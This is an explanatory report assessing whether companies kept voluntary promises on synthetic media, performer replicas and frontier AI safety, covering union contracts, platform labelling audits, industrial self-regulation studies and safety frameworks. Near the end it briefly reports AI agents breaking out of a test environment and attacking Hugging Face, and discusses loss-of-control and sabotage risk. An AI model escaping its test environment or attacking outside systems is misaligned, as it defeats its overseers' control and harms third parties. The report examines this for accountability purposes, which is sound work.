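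| Background actor's | Pay for the scan also covers use in the same film, unless the replica plays a principal role | Same protections without a scan |
| Synthetic performer, resembling no identifiable actor | Studio must notify the union and bargain | Stronger commitments to human performers, and wider damages |

The 2023 exceptions to the consent rules were broad. Studios could alter a performance without consent to adjust costume, timing, pitch or clarity, to make "an adjustment in dialogue", or to match the actor's lips and voice to a foreign language. They could also use independently made replicas without consent in satire, docudrama and other work that the First Amendment protects.

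The actor also has to judge the studio's estimate of days without having seen the work, because the replica did it. Consent given at hiring may not be entirely free. The union's guide describes no rule against passing over an actor who refuses, so some may sign to keep the part.

### What the 2026 negotiations changed

SAG-AFTRA and the studios agreed a new contract on 2 May 2026, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). Members ratified it with 91.42% in favour in a vote that closed on 4 June, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). It runs until 30 June 2030. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the AI terms.

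Several changes in the new contract fix gaps in the 2023 wording. Studios can now build a replica from footage shot for the film, so the new contract makes clear that an actor who was never scanned has the same rights as one who was. Under the old contract, studios could alter a performance without further consent as long as they stayed within what the actor had "scripted, performed and/or recorded", so a studio could have relied on a script written after the shoot. Now a script counts only if the performer received it by the last day of performing the scene. These changes do not prove that any studio had exploited the gaps.

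The union also reversed the rule on dubbing. A studio will need an actor's consent before using a replica to dub them into another language, but only for productions that begin principal photography on or after 1 July 2027.

Other clauses cover replicas after they are made. Studios must limit access to people with a legitimate business need and make reasonable efforts to prevent copying. They cannot use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could have refused to work, and they can never use a child's replica in nude or simulated sexual scenes. Unlike OpenAI's promise about Sora, the clauses also keep a studio responsible for a replica it sells, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same obligations in writing.

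Under the terms on synthetic performers, producers "do not intend" to use one in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it adds "significant additional value". Similar wording made most of the commitments in the elections accord impossible to check, but here the union can take a disputed case to an arbitrator, who decides what the words mean. Damages can also exceed what the studio would have paid a human actor. If they were limited to that fee, a studio would lose little by breaking the rule and waiting to see whether anyone objects.

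Studios conceded much less on AI training. If a studio is paid to license performances to an unaffiliated company for training a commercial, public-facing AI system, it must notify the union and, if asked, meet to discuss the licence. The clause does not require the actors' consent or any payment to them.

### How the union enforces a contract

Under most American union contracts, a complaint starts as a grievance, in which the union tells the employer which clause it believes the employer has broken and the two sides try to settle. If they fail, the union can take the case to a neutral arbitrator. The arbitrator's decision binds both sides, and courts seldom overturn it. The union usually decides whether to pursue a case, so even an actor with a good complaint has to persuade it to act. If it does, the actor gets experienced lawyers and some protection from facing a studio alone. Labour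 law also gives unions a right to information they need from employers to enforce the contract, a right that the auditors of Sora and Grok did not have.

A union can also file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees collective bargaining. The board considers whether the employer broke labour law, for example by changing working conditions without bargaining, not whether a replica is fair to an actor. A charge is an accusation, which the board's staff investigate before deciding whether to prosecute.

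### The AI Darth Vader in Fortnite

The best-known replica dispute, over a video game, followed this second route. In May 2025 Epic Games added to Fortnite a Darth Vader who talked with players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones, who died in 2024, had agreed to this kind of use. Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite* reports that he had signed a deal letting Respeecher, one of the first backers of Partnership on AI's framework, use his archived recordings. His family supported the Fortnite character.

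On 19 May SAG-AFTRA nevertheless filed a charge against Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that had signed the union's contract. According to the Associated Press, the union alleged that the company had replaced union members' work with AI-generated voices without giving notice or a chance to bargain. The union said it welcomed performers' and estates' control over their replicas, but objected on behalf of the actors who had previously matched Vader's "iconic rhythm and tone in video games". The National Law Review's *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back* (2025) likewise described the dispute as being about the process rather than the technology.

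Epic could therefore have had full consent to copy the voice and still have broken its union contract. Most promises about likeness protect the person whose face or voice a company copies. A union contract can also protect people whose work the copy replaces, such as the Vader imitators, whom the consent process would not have notified.

The union was on strike against major game companies when it filed. The strike, mainly over AI, lasted 320 days, and on 9 July members approved a new Interactive Media Agreement with 95% in favour. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit lists Activision, Electronic Arts and Disney among the companies covered. The agreement requires performers' consent to replicas, and developers must send those who consent a report on how they used the replica and calculated the pay, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Interactive Media Agreement After 320-Day Video Game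 Strike*. Performers, who have the most reason to look for breaches, can use these reports to find them. The union's guide to the 2023 film contract doesn't mention a similar reporting requirement.

The charge seems to have ended without a ruling. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025) reported that the union withdrew it at the end of July. The report relied on posts on X, one of them from a Fortnite leaker, and neither side had confirmed it. The timing suggests the new agreement settled the matter, but the union may also have doubted its case. A withdrawal for either reason would not show whether Epic committed a breach.

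In April 2026, Epic extended the idea by unveiling a feature that lets people who build their own Fortnite worlds add talking AI characters. The feature uses models from Google and ElevenLabs, and most of these builders have presumably never signed a union contract.

### What a record of disputes hides

The public hears about studios' compliance through disputes. An audit would instead start with a list of the replicas studios had made and check whether each had a signed description, a payment and a use that matched the description. Without a count of replicas, it is impossible to tell from one public accusation whether studios broke their rules once or hundreds of times.

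Some breaches are also far more likely than others to cause a dispute. A lead actor will soon hear about an unauthorised scene in a released film, but a background actor might never notice that a studio reused their scan in a crowd. An actor paid for three days' use of a replica may have no reason to suspect that the studio owed them for four. Performers who depend on the same few studios for their next job may prefer not to complain. Many grievances end in private settlements, which leave no public finding.

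News coverage can also make breaches look more common or more serious than they are. Unions have reasons to publicise a dispute during negotiations, and a famous character attracts reporters whether or not the breach was serious. A year with few grievances under the 2026 contract would be weak evidence that studios were complying, and a sudden increase could simply mean that performers had learned their rights.

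### State laws and the NO FAKES Act

California and New York have passed laws that extend part of the union's agreement to performers outside the union. Since January 2025, neither state enforces certain contract terms that let a digital replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person. A term is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer also had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiation. A vague term can therefore still be enforceable if a lawyer advised the performer.

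A second Californian law requires the estate's consent before a film, television programme or recording uses a dead performer's replica, with exceptions for uses such as news and satire. New York has required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers since June 2026 (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026), but that rule does not apply to the films themselves.

The NO FAKES Act, which OpenAI and SAG-AFTRA endorsed in their joint statement about Sora, would go further by giving every individual a federal intellectual property right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. Both people and companies could be liable for producing or distributing an unauthorised replica (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). Actors would no longer need a union contract, or a union willing to act, to challenge one.

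Three earlier versions of the bill stalled before a committee vote. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the current one unanimously on 18 June 2026, but Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* records First Amendment concerns from the Republican senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, and reservations from the Democrat Alex Padilla about the obligations the bill would place on digital platforms. After the committee vote, the bill still needed to pass the full Senate and the House, where María Elvira Salazar and Madeleine Dean had introduced a companion bill. How it would interact with existing state laws was also unsettled.

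### Verdict

Netflix's promise on consent cannot be checked, because Netflix and its partners hold the signed forms and approvals, and a partner that never asked for consent would leave no record with either. This finding applies only to Netflix, since other studios may run their policies differently.

Outsiders cannot check the studios' contractual promises either, but the union can demand records and an arbitrator can order payment. The 2026 terms are too new to have much of a track record, and the dubbing rule has not taken effect. This report does not rate Epic's conduct over Darth Vader because no one ruled on the charge.

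## Which features go with promises being kept

None of the seven promises was rated simply "kept". At best, a company did part of what it had promised, or did it only after being caught breaking the promise. Some companies fixed a failure within weeks, while others left the same gap open for years. The table lists each verdict beside six features that might explain the difference, coded for the period the verdict covers. Film studios have two rows because Netflix's own policy and the union contract differ on several features.

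| Promise | Verdict | Measurable | One company can keep it alone | Cheap outside test | Costs revenue or engagement | Watcher with leverage | Law in force or dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI output (White House) | Partly kept | Partly | Yes | Yes | A little | No | Yes |
| Labelling AI posts (platforms) | Partly kept | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Elections accord | Mostly cannot be checked | No | Partly | No | A little | Partly | No |
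| Real people in Sora | Kept only after exposure; partly abandoned for private individuals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For performers only | Partly |
| Consent rules for voice cloning | Partly kept; Speechify cannot be checked | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| @Grok and photographs of real people | Partly kept | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Netflix guidance on replicas | Cannot be checked | Yes | Partly | No | A little | No | Partly |
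| Union contracts on replicas | Outsiders cannot check | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |

A promise is measurable if an outsider could say what would break it. One video would break Sora's promise, one altered photograph would break @Grok's, and one missing consent form would break the promise in either studio row. The White House never defined "robust", so only a missing mark would clearly break that promise. TikTok and YouTube name signals they read, while Google's broader statement promised only an effort. Voice-cloning rules bind customers, so a clone made without consent breaks the customer's promise more clearly than the company's. Signatories of the elections accord promised to "seek" and "support", and no conduct would clearly break those promises.

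OpenAI, X, the voice-cloning companies and the makers of image generators could each change their own product without waiting for others. A platform needs generators to leave signals it can read. The accord combined a company's own detection work with shared tools. Netflix relies on production partners to ask for consent, while a studio bound by the union contract deals with the performer directly.

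Auditors can test five of the promises in a few days with a few subscriptions. They downloaded pictures, posted files, requested a famous actor's likeness, cloned a colleague's voice or submitted photographs of themselves. The accord was harder to test because auditors had to find real election deepfakes and prove that they were fake. The promise on replicas is also harder to test because the evidence is in production offices.

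Marks on AI output may put some users off, but they also help developers keep that output out of their training data. The accord and Netflix's paperwork took up staff time more than they reduced audiences. Labels can reduce engagement, and each consent check loses a voice-cloning company some customers. Sora's refusal to depict celebrities stopped users from making clips they wanted. xAI had marketed Grok's permissiveness as a selling point, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026). Under the union contract, paying for a replica's estimated working days removes most of the saving from using the replica.

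Someone monitoring a company's promise has leverage if they can punish the company or withhold something it wants. The actors' union and the talent agencies could do that to OpenAI, the union can take a studio to arbitration, and two governments blocked Grok. The Oversight Board can overrule Meta on a post but only advise on rules, and it has no authority over other platforms. Senator Warner could embarrass the accord's signatories with letters. Nobody had comparable leverage over voice-cloning companies or Netflix's guidance. Wang and colleagues note that the White House created no mechanism to monitor its commitments.

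When researchers tested generators in 2025, the EU had already set a start date for its marking duty. European law suggests that platforms use labels but does not strictly require them, and California's duty for platforms starts in January 2027. The accord expired 19 months before Europe's deepfake rule began. State laws cover some uses of replicas and cloned voices. In Grok's case, the law clearly forbade sexual images of children, but few laws covered images of an adult in a bikini. A law with a set start date can help before it applies. In January 2026, the Illinois Attorney General pressed xAI by citing the federal duty to remove intimate images, four months before that duty took effect.

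Promises that are easy to test have very mixed records of being kept. Easy testing determines whether anyone knows what a company did. The promises that outsiders cannot check all lack an easy test, which is close to true by definition.

Of these features, pressure from a powerful party is most closely associated with how quickly companies acted. OpenAI conceded its failure on performers three weeks after releasing Sora, and X announced its block 16 days after the surge in requests. Speechify still had no working consent check in July 2026, 16 months after Consumer Reports easily cloned a staff member's voice there. OpenAI took nearly three years to add an invisible watermark to its images when no powerful party was pressing for one. Fixes also tended to cover only the cases that drew pressure. OpenAI later let users vouch for the consent of private individuals, who have no union, and X's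 block left out the Grok app and website, where the results did not appear in public threads.

Whether companies kept their promises was less closely tied to how much they had to give up. OpenAI and X gave up something their users wanted and still moved faster than generator makers, who had little to lose by marking files.

### Contrasts within cases

Comparing promises about voices with promises about elections changes too many things at once. Some cases contain tighter comparisons.

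Google and Meta run both generators and platforms, so an auditor can compare how each company performs in the two roles. In the September 2026 upload test, Google's generator put two kinds of hidden signal into its files, but YouTube failed to label videos from OpenAI and Grok that carried Content Credentials. Across all generators in the test, 15 of 17 files carried a machine-readable signal. Across all platforms, 52 uploads had such a signal, and 34 of them (65%) were labeled.

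Displaying a label is harder than embedding a signal because the platform has to read other companies' formats, and because a visible label may drive viewers away, while a hidden mark does not. Posts made with a platform's own tool help to separate these explanations, because labelling them needs no cooperation but reduces engagement at least as much. The platforms labelled all six such uploads, against 30 of the 53 made with other companies' tools. This suggests that coordination is the bigger obstacle. But six uploads are very few, and in October 2025 Google and Meta had regularly failed to label files from their own generators, which needed no coordination with other companies. Embedding is not easy for everyone either, since most small image apps in the 2025 study added no mark at all.

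The features in the table do less to explain the difference between LinkedIn and Instagram, which match on almost all of them. In March 2026 LinkedIn labelled far more of the same three generators' files, because it read Content Credentials and Instagram seemed not to. Ownership does not explain this, because LinkedIn's parent, Microsoft, co-founded the standards body behind Content Credentials and Instagram's parent, Meta, sat on its steering committee. Engagement might explain the gap in March, since people go to Instagram mainly for pictures and video, but it does not explain why Instagram was labelling every test file with verifiable credentials by September, when its business had not changed. Most likely, Meta gave the work higher priority during those six months, which none of the six features captures.

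Netflix's guidance and the union contracts both call for documented consent before a company copies a performer. Under the contracts, the union can also demand records and an arbitrator can order payment. No outsider has a count of replicas under either arrangement, so it isn't possible to confirm that studios comply better under the contracts, as one would expect. The union found gaps in its 2023 terms and bargained to close them in 2026, whereas Netflix can tighten or loosen its guidance on its own, as OpenAI did when it loosened its rule on photographs.

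### Why labelling rose in 2026

Platforms probably labelled more AI posts in 2026 than in 2025, although the audits differ too much to measure the increase. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the labelled share of posts in their large sample rose steadily with upload date. They list three possible reasons: more AI-generated uploads, better detection, and more creators labelling their own work. Only the last two are improvements, because if AI posts double and a platform catches the same proportion of them, the labelled share of all posts also doubles. Some older posts also had labels, perhaps added long after upload, so a post's date does not show when its label appeared.

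The rise is not visible everywhere. A 2025 study by Kuipers, which Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise, found labels on 52% of YouTube Shorts and 38% of TikTok videos with AI hashtags. The 2026 searches for AI-related words found labels on 33% of YouTube posts and 50% of TikTok posts. Searches for a word like "ai" also return posts that only discuss the subject, so YouTube's apparent drop and TikTok's apparent rise may not reflect real changes in labelling.

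Repeated audits may well explain why Instagram started reading Content Credentials some time after Indicator published Instagram's poor score. They are unlikely to explain the change at X, which had no AI labels in January 2026 but was applying them automatically by August, because Indicator left X out of both its audits. During those months, X was under pressure from regulators over Grok.

YouTube's improvement looks more like the result of better tools. Its labelling rate rose sharply for videos uploaded in the third quarter of 2026, and Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest a link with the internal detection system that YouTube introduced in May. Platforms also had more markers to detect, because Google had begun attaching Content Credentials more consistently by March and OpenAI added SynthID in May.

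Rijsbosch and colleagues think the AI Act's marking duty may have led more generators to add machine-readable signals, which platforms then read. The duty did not directly apply to platforms that only host content, and generators already on the European market had until 2 December to comply. Many therefore did not yet have to comply in September, though companies do prepare early. Meta's rule requiring users to label realistic AI images took effect on 2 December, the day that grace period ended and a month before California's duty on platforms. The timing suggests a link to these laws, but Meta may have had other reasons for choosing that date.

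A fairly easy experiment could distinguish between some of these explanations. An auditor who had kept the files from October 2025 could upload them again, unchanged. If a platform now labels files that it missed then, the platform has changed. If it still misses them but labels new files from the same tools, the generators have changed.

The auditor could test for the effect of law by posting identical files from accounts in the EU and in countries without similar laws. A difference in how the files were treated would be good evidence that law matters, but finding none would prove little, because companies often run one system worldwide.

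The effect of audits is the hardest to isolate. Doing so would require monthly tests that began well before any audit was published and included platforms the audit did not name. If compliance jumped soon after publication, and only on the named platforms, that would be hard to explain except as an effect of the audit. Regulators can find out more quickly by asking a company for dated records of its engineering decisions.

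### What other industries' programmes achieved

The table's eight cases are too few to separate the effects of six features, particularly when the features tend to occur together. Promises about a person's likeness tend to be concrete and easy to test, and to involve someone with a reason to complain. Promises about disclosure tend to be easy to test but lack the other two features. The table therefore cannot distinguish the effect of a clear promise from the effect of having someone who would complain. Anyone coding these cases also knows how they ended, which makes it easy to see leverage wherever a company gave way.

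Auditors also introduce bias by looking where they expect failure. Reuters tested Grok after a scandal, and Consumer Reports tested voice cloning because of fraud. A company that quietly keeps its promises is less likely to be tested, which may be one reason no case here was rated "kept". Even when a company does what it promised, the promise may not be the cause, since most of the large generator companies that never signed the White House commitments also marked their images.

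Researchers in environmental policy have had better data. American factories have had to report their toxic emissions plant by plant since 1987, and *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used those reports to test Responsible Care. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created this programme in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and other accidents had damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each company decided how far to cut pollution. Companies assessed themselves every year with no requirement for outside verification, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

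King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Firms that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to be members of the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The second result was weaker and no longer statistically significant in a stricter model that compared each firm with itself over time. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not speed up members' improvement. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report progress that its membership had not caused.

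King and Lenox describe how a shared code can act as a "smoke screen", because outsiders can no longer tell good performers from bad ones by how each responds to criticism. The elections accord carried a similar risk. Its announcement listed companies that later reported three times alongside companies that reported nothing until the year was almost over.

Later studies of the same programme reached opposite results for pollution and accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that the programme reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year using one method and 0.66 using another. Both results could be right. An accident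 damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while steady emissions do it little harm, so a voluntary code may work best where the company already partly wants to do what the code requires. Large AI developers' marking of images fits that explanation.

King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders". Their example was the American nuclear industry, whose association inspects reactors with the backing of a government regulator. Responsible Care partly tested this idea in 2005, when it made certification by an outside body compulsory. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 facilities before and after the change and found no significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit, but the result is a reason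 not to assume that an outside auditor is enough.

A regulator's attention seems to matter more. Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) followed American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when no explicit threat of sanctions had prompted the promise. Those with poor records were less likely to. Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* quotes Short's view that activists can supply "another set of eyeballs". On this evidence, audits by groups such as Indicator and AI Forensics could help even though the groups cannot fine anybody. X made its promise about Grok two days after Ofcom opened an investigation, and Short and Toffel would expect a company to keep that kind of promise less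 reliably.

Some voluntary programmes work. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Regulation* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a company's environmental duties. It compared 151 certified American facilities with more than 3,500 uncertified ones and estimated that certification cut the time a facility spent in breach of air pollution rules by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year. The reported averages differ by only about one point (11.4% against 12.5%), so most of that estimate comes from the model's correction for which facilities chose to join. The benefit was somewhat larger for facilities without a perfect record.

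ISO 14001 had no obvious way of punishing members, but it required outside audits every year. Managers and regulators repeatedly told Potoski and Prakash that these audits prevented shirking. The program also operated alongside air pollution law enforced by inspectors, and Potoski and Prakash do not claim that it would have worked without those inspectors.

King's later summary, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, lists impartial checks, outside coercion and forums where members can revise the rules among the features of successful programmes. Of the seven cases, only the union contracts clearly have all three. Synthetic media also has nothing like the emissions register. The EU's moderation database comes closest, but users cannot filter it for labelling decisions.

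### When a broken promise counts as deception

A voluntary promise can create a legal duty for the company that makes it. The Consumer Federation of America invoked Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act against Speechify. Under that section, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, according to Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services*. Material means that it would probably affect what the consumer does. The commission does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive, and most states have similar laws that their attorneys general enforce.

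A broken pledge is more likely to meet the test if its wording was precise and its audience relied on it. No reasonable person would take "working toward" as a guarantee. A broken promise to mark images would be false, but its materiality is doubtful, because people choosing an image generator may not care about marks and the viewers who do care are not choosing a product. The case is stronger for platform labels, since users may trust an unlabelled video because the platform said it would label fakes. It is stronger still for a claim that a chatbot will no longer undress people in photographs, because that could easily affect whether someone posts a picture of their children on X.

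The only clear use of this law against a synthetic media promise is Virginia's suit over Grok, filed in November 2026, which alleges that X's January statements about its restrictions were deceptive. But Virginia and Oregon mainly object to how the companies designed and sold Grok. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, argued that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". The company blamed users who misused the tool and said it acts against their accounts and notifies the police.

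Other officials have used consumer law without relying on the January promise. Baltimore sued xAI in March for promoting Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people, according to GigaLaw's *Baltimore Sues xAI, Alleges Grok Chatbot Violates Consumer Protection Law*. California's attorney general sent xAI a letter that ordered it to stop and cited its promotion of "spicy mode", according to ConsumerAffairs' *California orders xAI's Grok to halt alleged deepfake abuse*. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) had urged regulators in January to apply laws on unfair and deceptive practices, and insisted that the images were not a case of "AI gone rogue".

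The Federal Trade Commission does not appear to have brought a case over a promise to mark, label or obtain consent for synthetic media. Its earlier AI work mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what products could do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*. The policy it proposed in July 2026 concerns companies that secretly steer their models' answers. The commission also states in the proposal that AI products have no exemption from Section 5, so it could still pursue a broken pledge.

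Deception law gives a precise promise more legal weight than a vague one and gives no weight to a promise the company never made. A cautious lawyer would therefore steer a company towards the vague wording of the elections accord and away from the precise wording of OpenAI's safety document for Sora. If the court in Virginia's case accepts that X's January statement covered only the @Grok account, other companies will have a reason to word their promises just as narrowly.

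## Whether this record bears on frontier safety pledges

A frontier safety pledge is a company's promise about how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable AI models, such as help with making biological weapons or AI systems that escape human control. Many of the companies that promised to mark or label synthetic media have also made frontier safety pledges. Breaking one of these pledges could do far more damage than failing to label a video, so it matters whether the companies' conduct on synthetic media helps predict how they will treat them.

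### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds.

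That clause is firmer than anything in the elections accord, but the text gives companies several ways to avoid it. Their approaches "may evolve", as long as they publish their reasons. They may withhold sensitive commercial information if the harm of releasing it would outweigh the benefit to society. They must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to check them. The signatories also promised to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, which repeats the White House promise on marking.

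Four more companies joined later. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists who has published what in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Status on METR's list | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower (2) | IBM, Samsung |
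| Published none (6) | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The signatories therefore partly kept the promise to publish, which was the easiest part of the pledge to keep and to check. The Seoul summit did not prompt all twelve frameworks, because companies began publishing them in September 2023, before the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In July 2026, more than two years after the summit, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was still asking Mistral and Zhipu, now Z.ai, for a full framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the signatories' policies, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B- (Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*).

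At the 2023 Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet done so.

### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the measures were not ready.

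In October 2024 Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short of the letter of the policy during the first year. These included finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability out of some tests. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders would probably never have found them, so the admission counts in the company's favour, but Anthropic also extended the missed deadline from three months to six.

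The largest change came on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The table draws on that text and on Williams and Freund's comparison in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, with an exception if rivals lacked similar safeguards | Delay promised only in two situations that depend on rivals |
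| Protecting models from theft by states | Required at a higher level of capability | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Threshold at a model able to do an entry-level researcher's job | Threshold at a model able to double the pace of AI progress |
| Reporting on risk | System cards for new models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models |

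Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay one if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Neither promise applies when several companies are close in capability and at least one company is careless, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most.

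Anthropic argues that risk depends on what every developer does. If one pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it withdrew the commitment before it had been tested.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They point out that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards and that the old policy had always contained an exception in a footnote. That policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive measures or a pause. They prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it would not keep. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepted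 in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

On 10 February Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold of being able to do an entry-level researcher's job, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Two weeks later the new policy removed that threshold. The timing is uncomfortable but does not prove evasion, since a rewrite of this size must have begun well before 10 February and Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, but it does show how easily a company can change a threshold that its models are approaching.

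On the scale used for the media promises, Anthropic abandoned its pause commitment. The Risk Reports are a real addition, but they are not equivalent to a pause, which prevents a risk instead of only disclosing it. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company is.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The closest parallel among the media promises is OpenAI's decision to accept a Sora user's word that other people had consented.

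### What the law has turned into duties

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they evaluate and reduce risks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, puts the penalty at up to $1 million per violation. Williams and Freund add that the law also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk.

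The duty to follow the framework is new, but each company still decides what its framework contains. SB 53 does not require a company to promise a pause. Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework to meet its legal obligations and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for regulators alongside its older Preparedness Framework. A company can therefore keep its more ambitious promises in a document that the law may not cover.

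The European Union sets the duties itself in Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties also apply to companies that do not sign. Article 93 also lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that SB 53 does not give California.

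OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, says that the company will assess each new model and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each tier has its own safeguards. In September, in an early public test of SB 53, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times by releasing a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers.

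OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the governance framework as explaining how its practices fit regulators' requirements. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control. That was the most relevant category in a summer when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

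The complaint is strong on the facts, because anyone can check the documents published with the models for the tiers. California has to decide whether leaving them out breaks the law. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, but that suit is about the Hugging Face attack, which the state called a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

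After the attack, OpenAI wrote to California's governor to propose strengthening a state law, SB 53, by adding independent audits and shutdown controls, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the company's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. The critics reply that OpenAI's own reforms remain voluntary.

### Reasons to expect the same pattern

Nine of the 16 original Seoul signatories had already signed the White House commitments. A company that fails to detect Content Credentials it claims to read may be no more reliable about promises that nobody can test. xAI also signed in Seoul, and the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's thresholds to its decisions about releasing models.

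With frontier safety pledges, as with commitments on AI-generated media, a company usually writes its own promise, judges whether it has kept it, and can change it by publishing a new page.

The strongest numbers come from Wang and colleagues, who scored 16 companies on eight White House commitments. Securing model weights, which a thief would need to copy a model, had the lowest average score, 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws averaged 34%. Both commitments are closer to frontier safety than to deepfakes.

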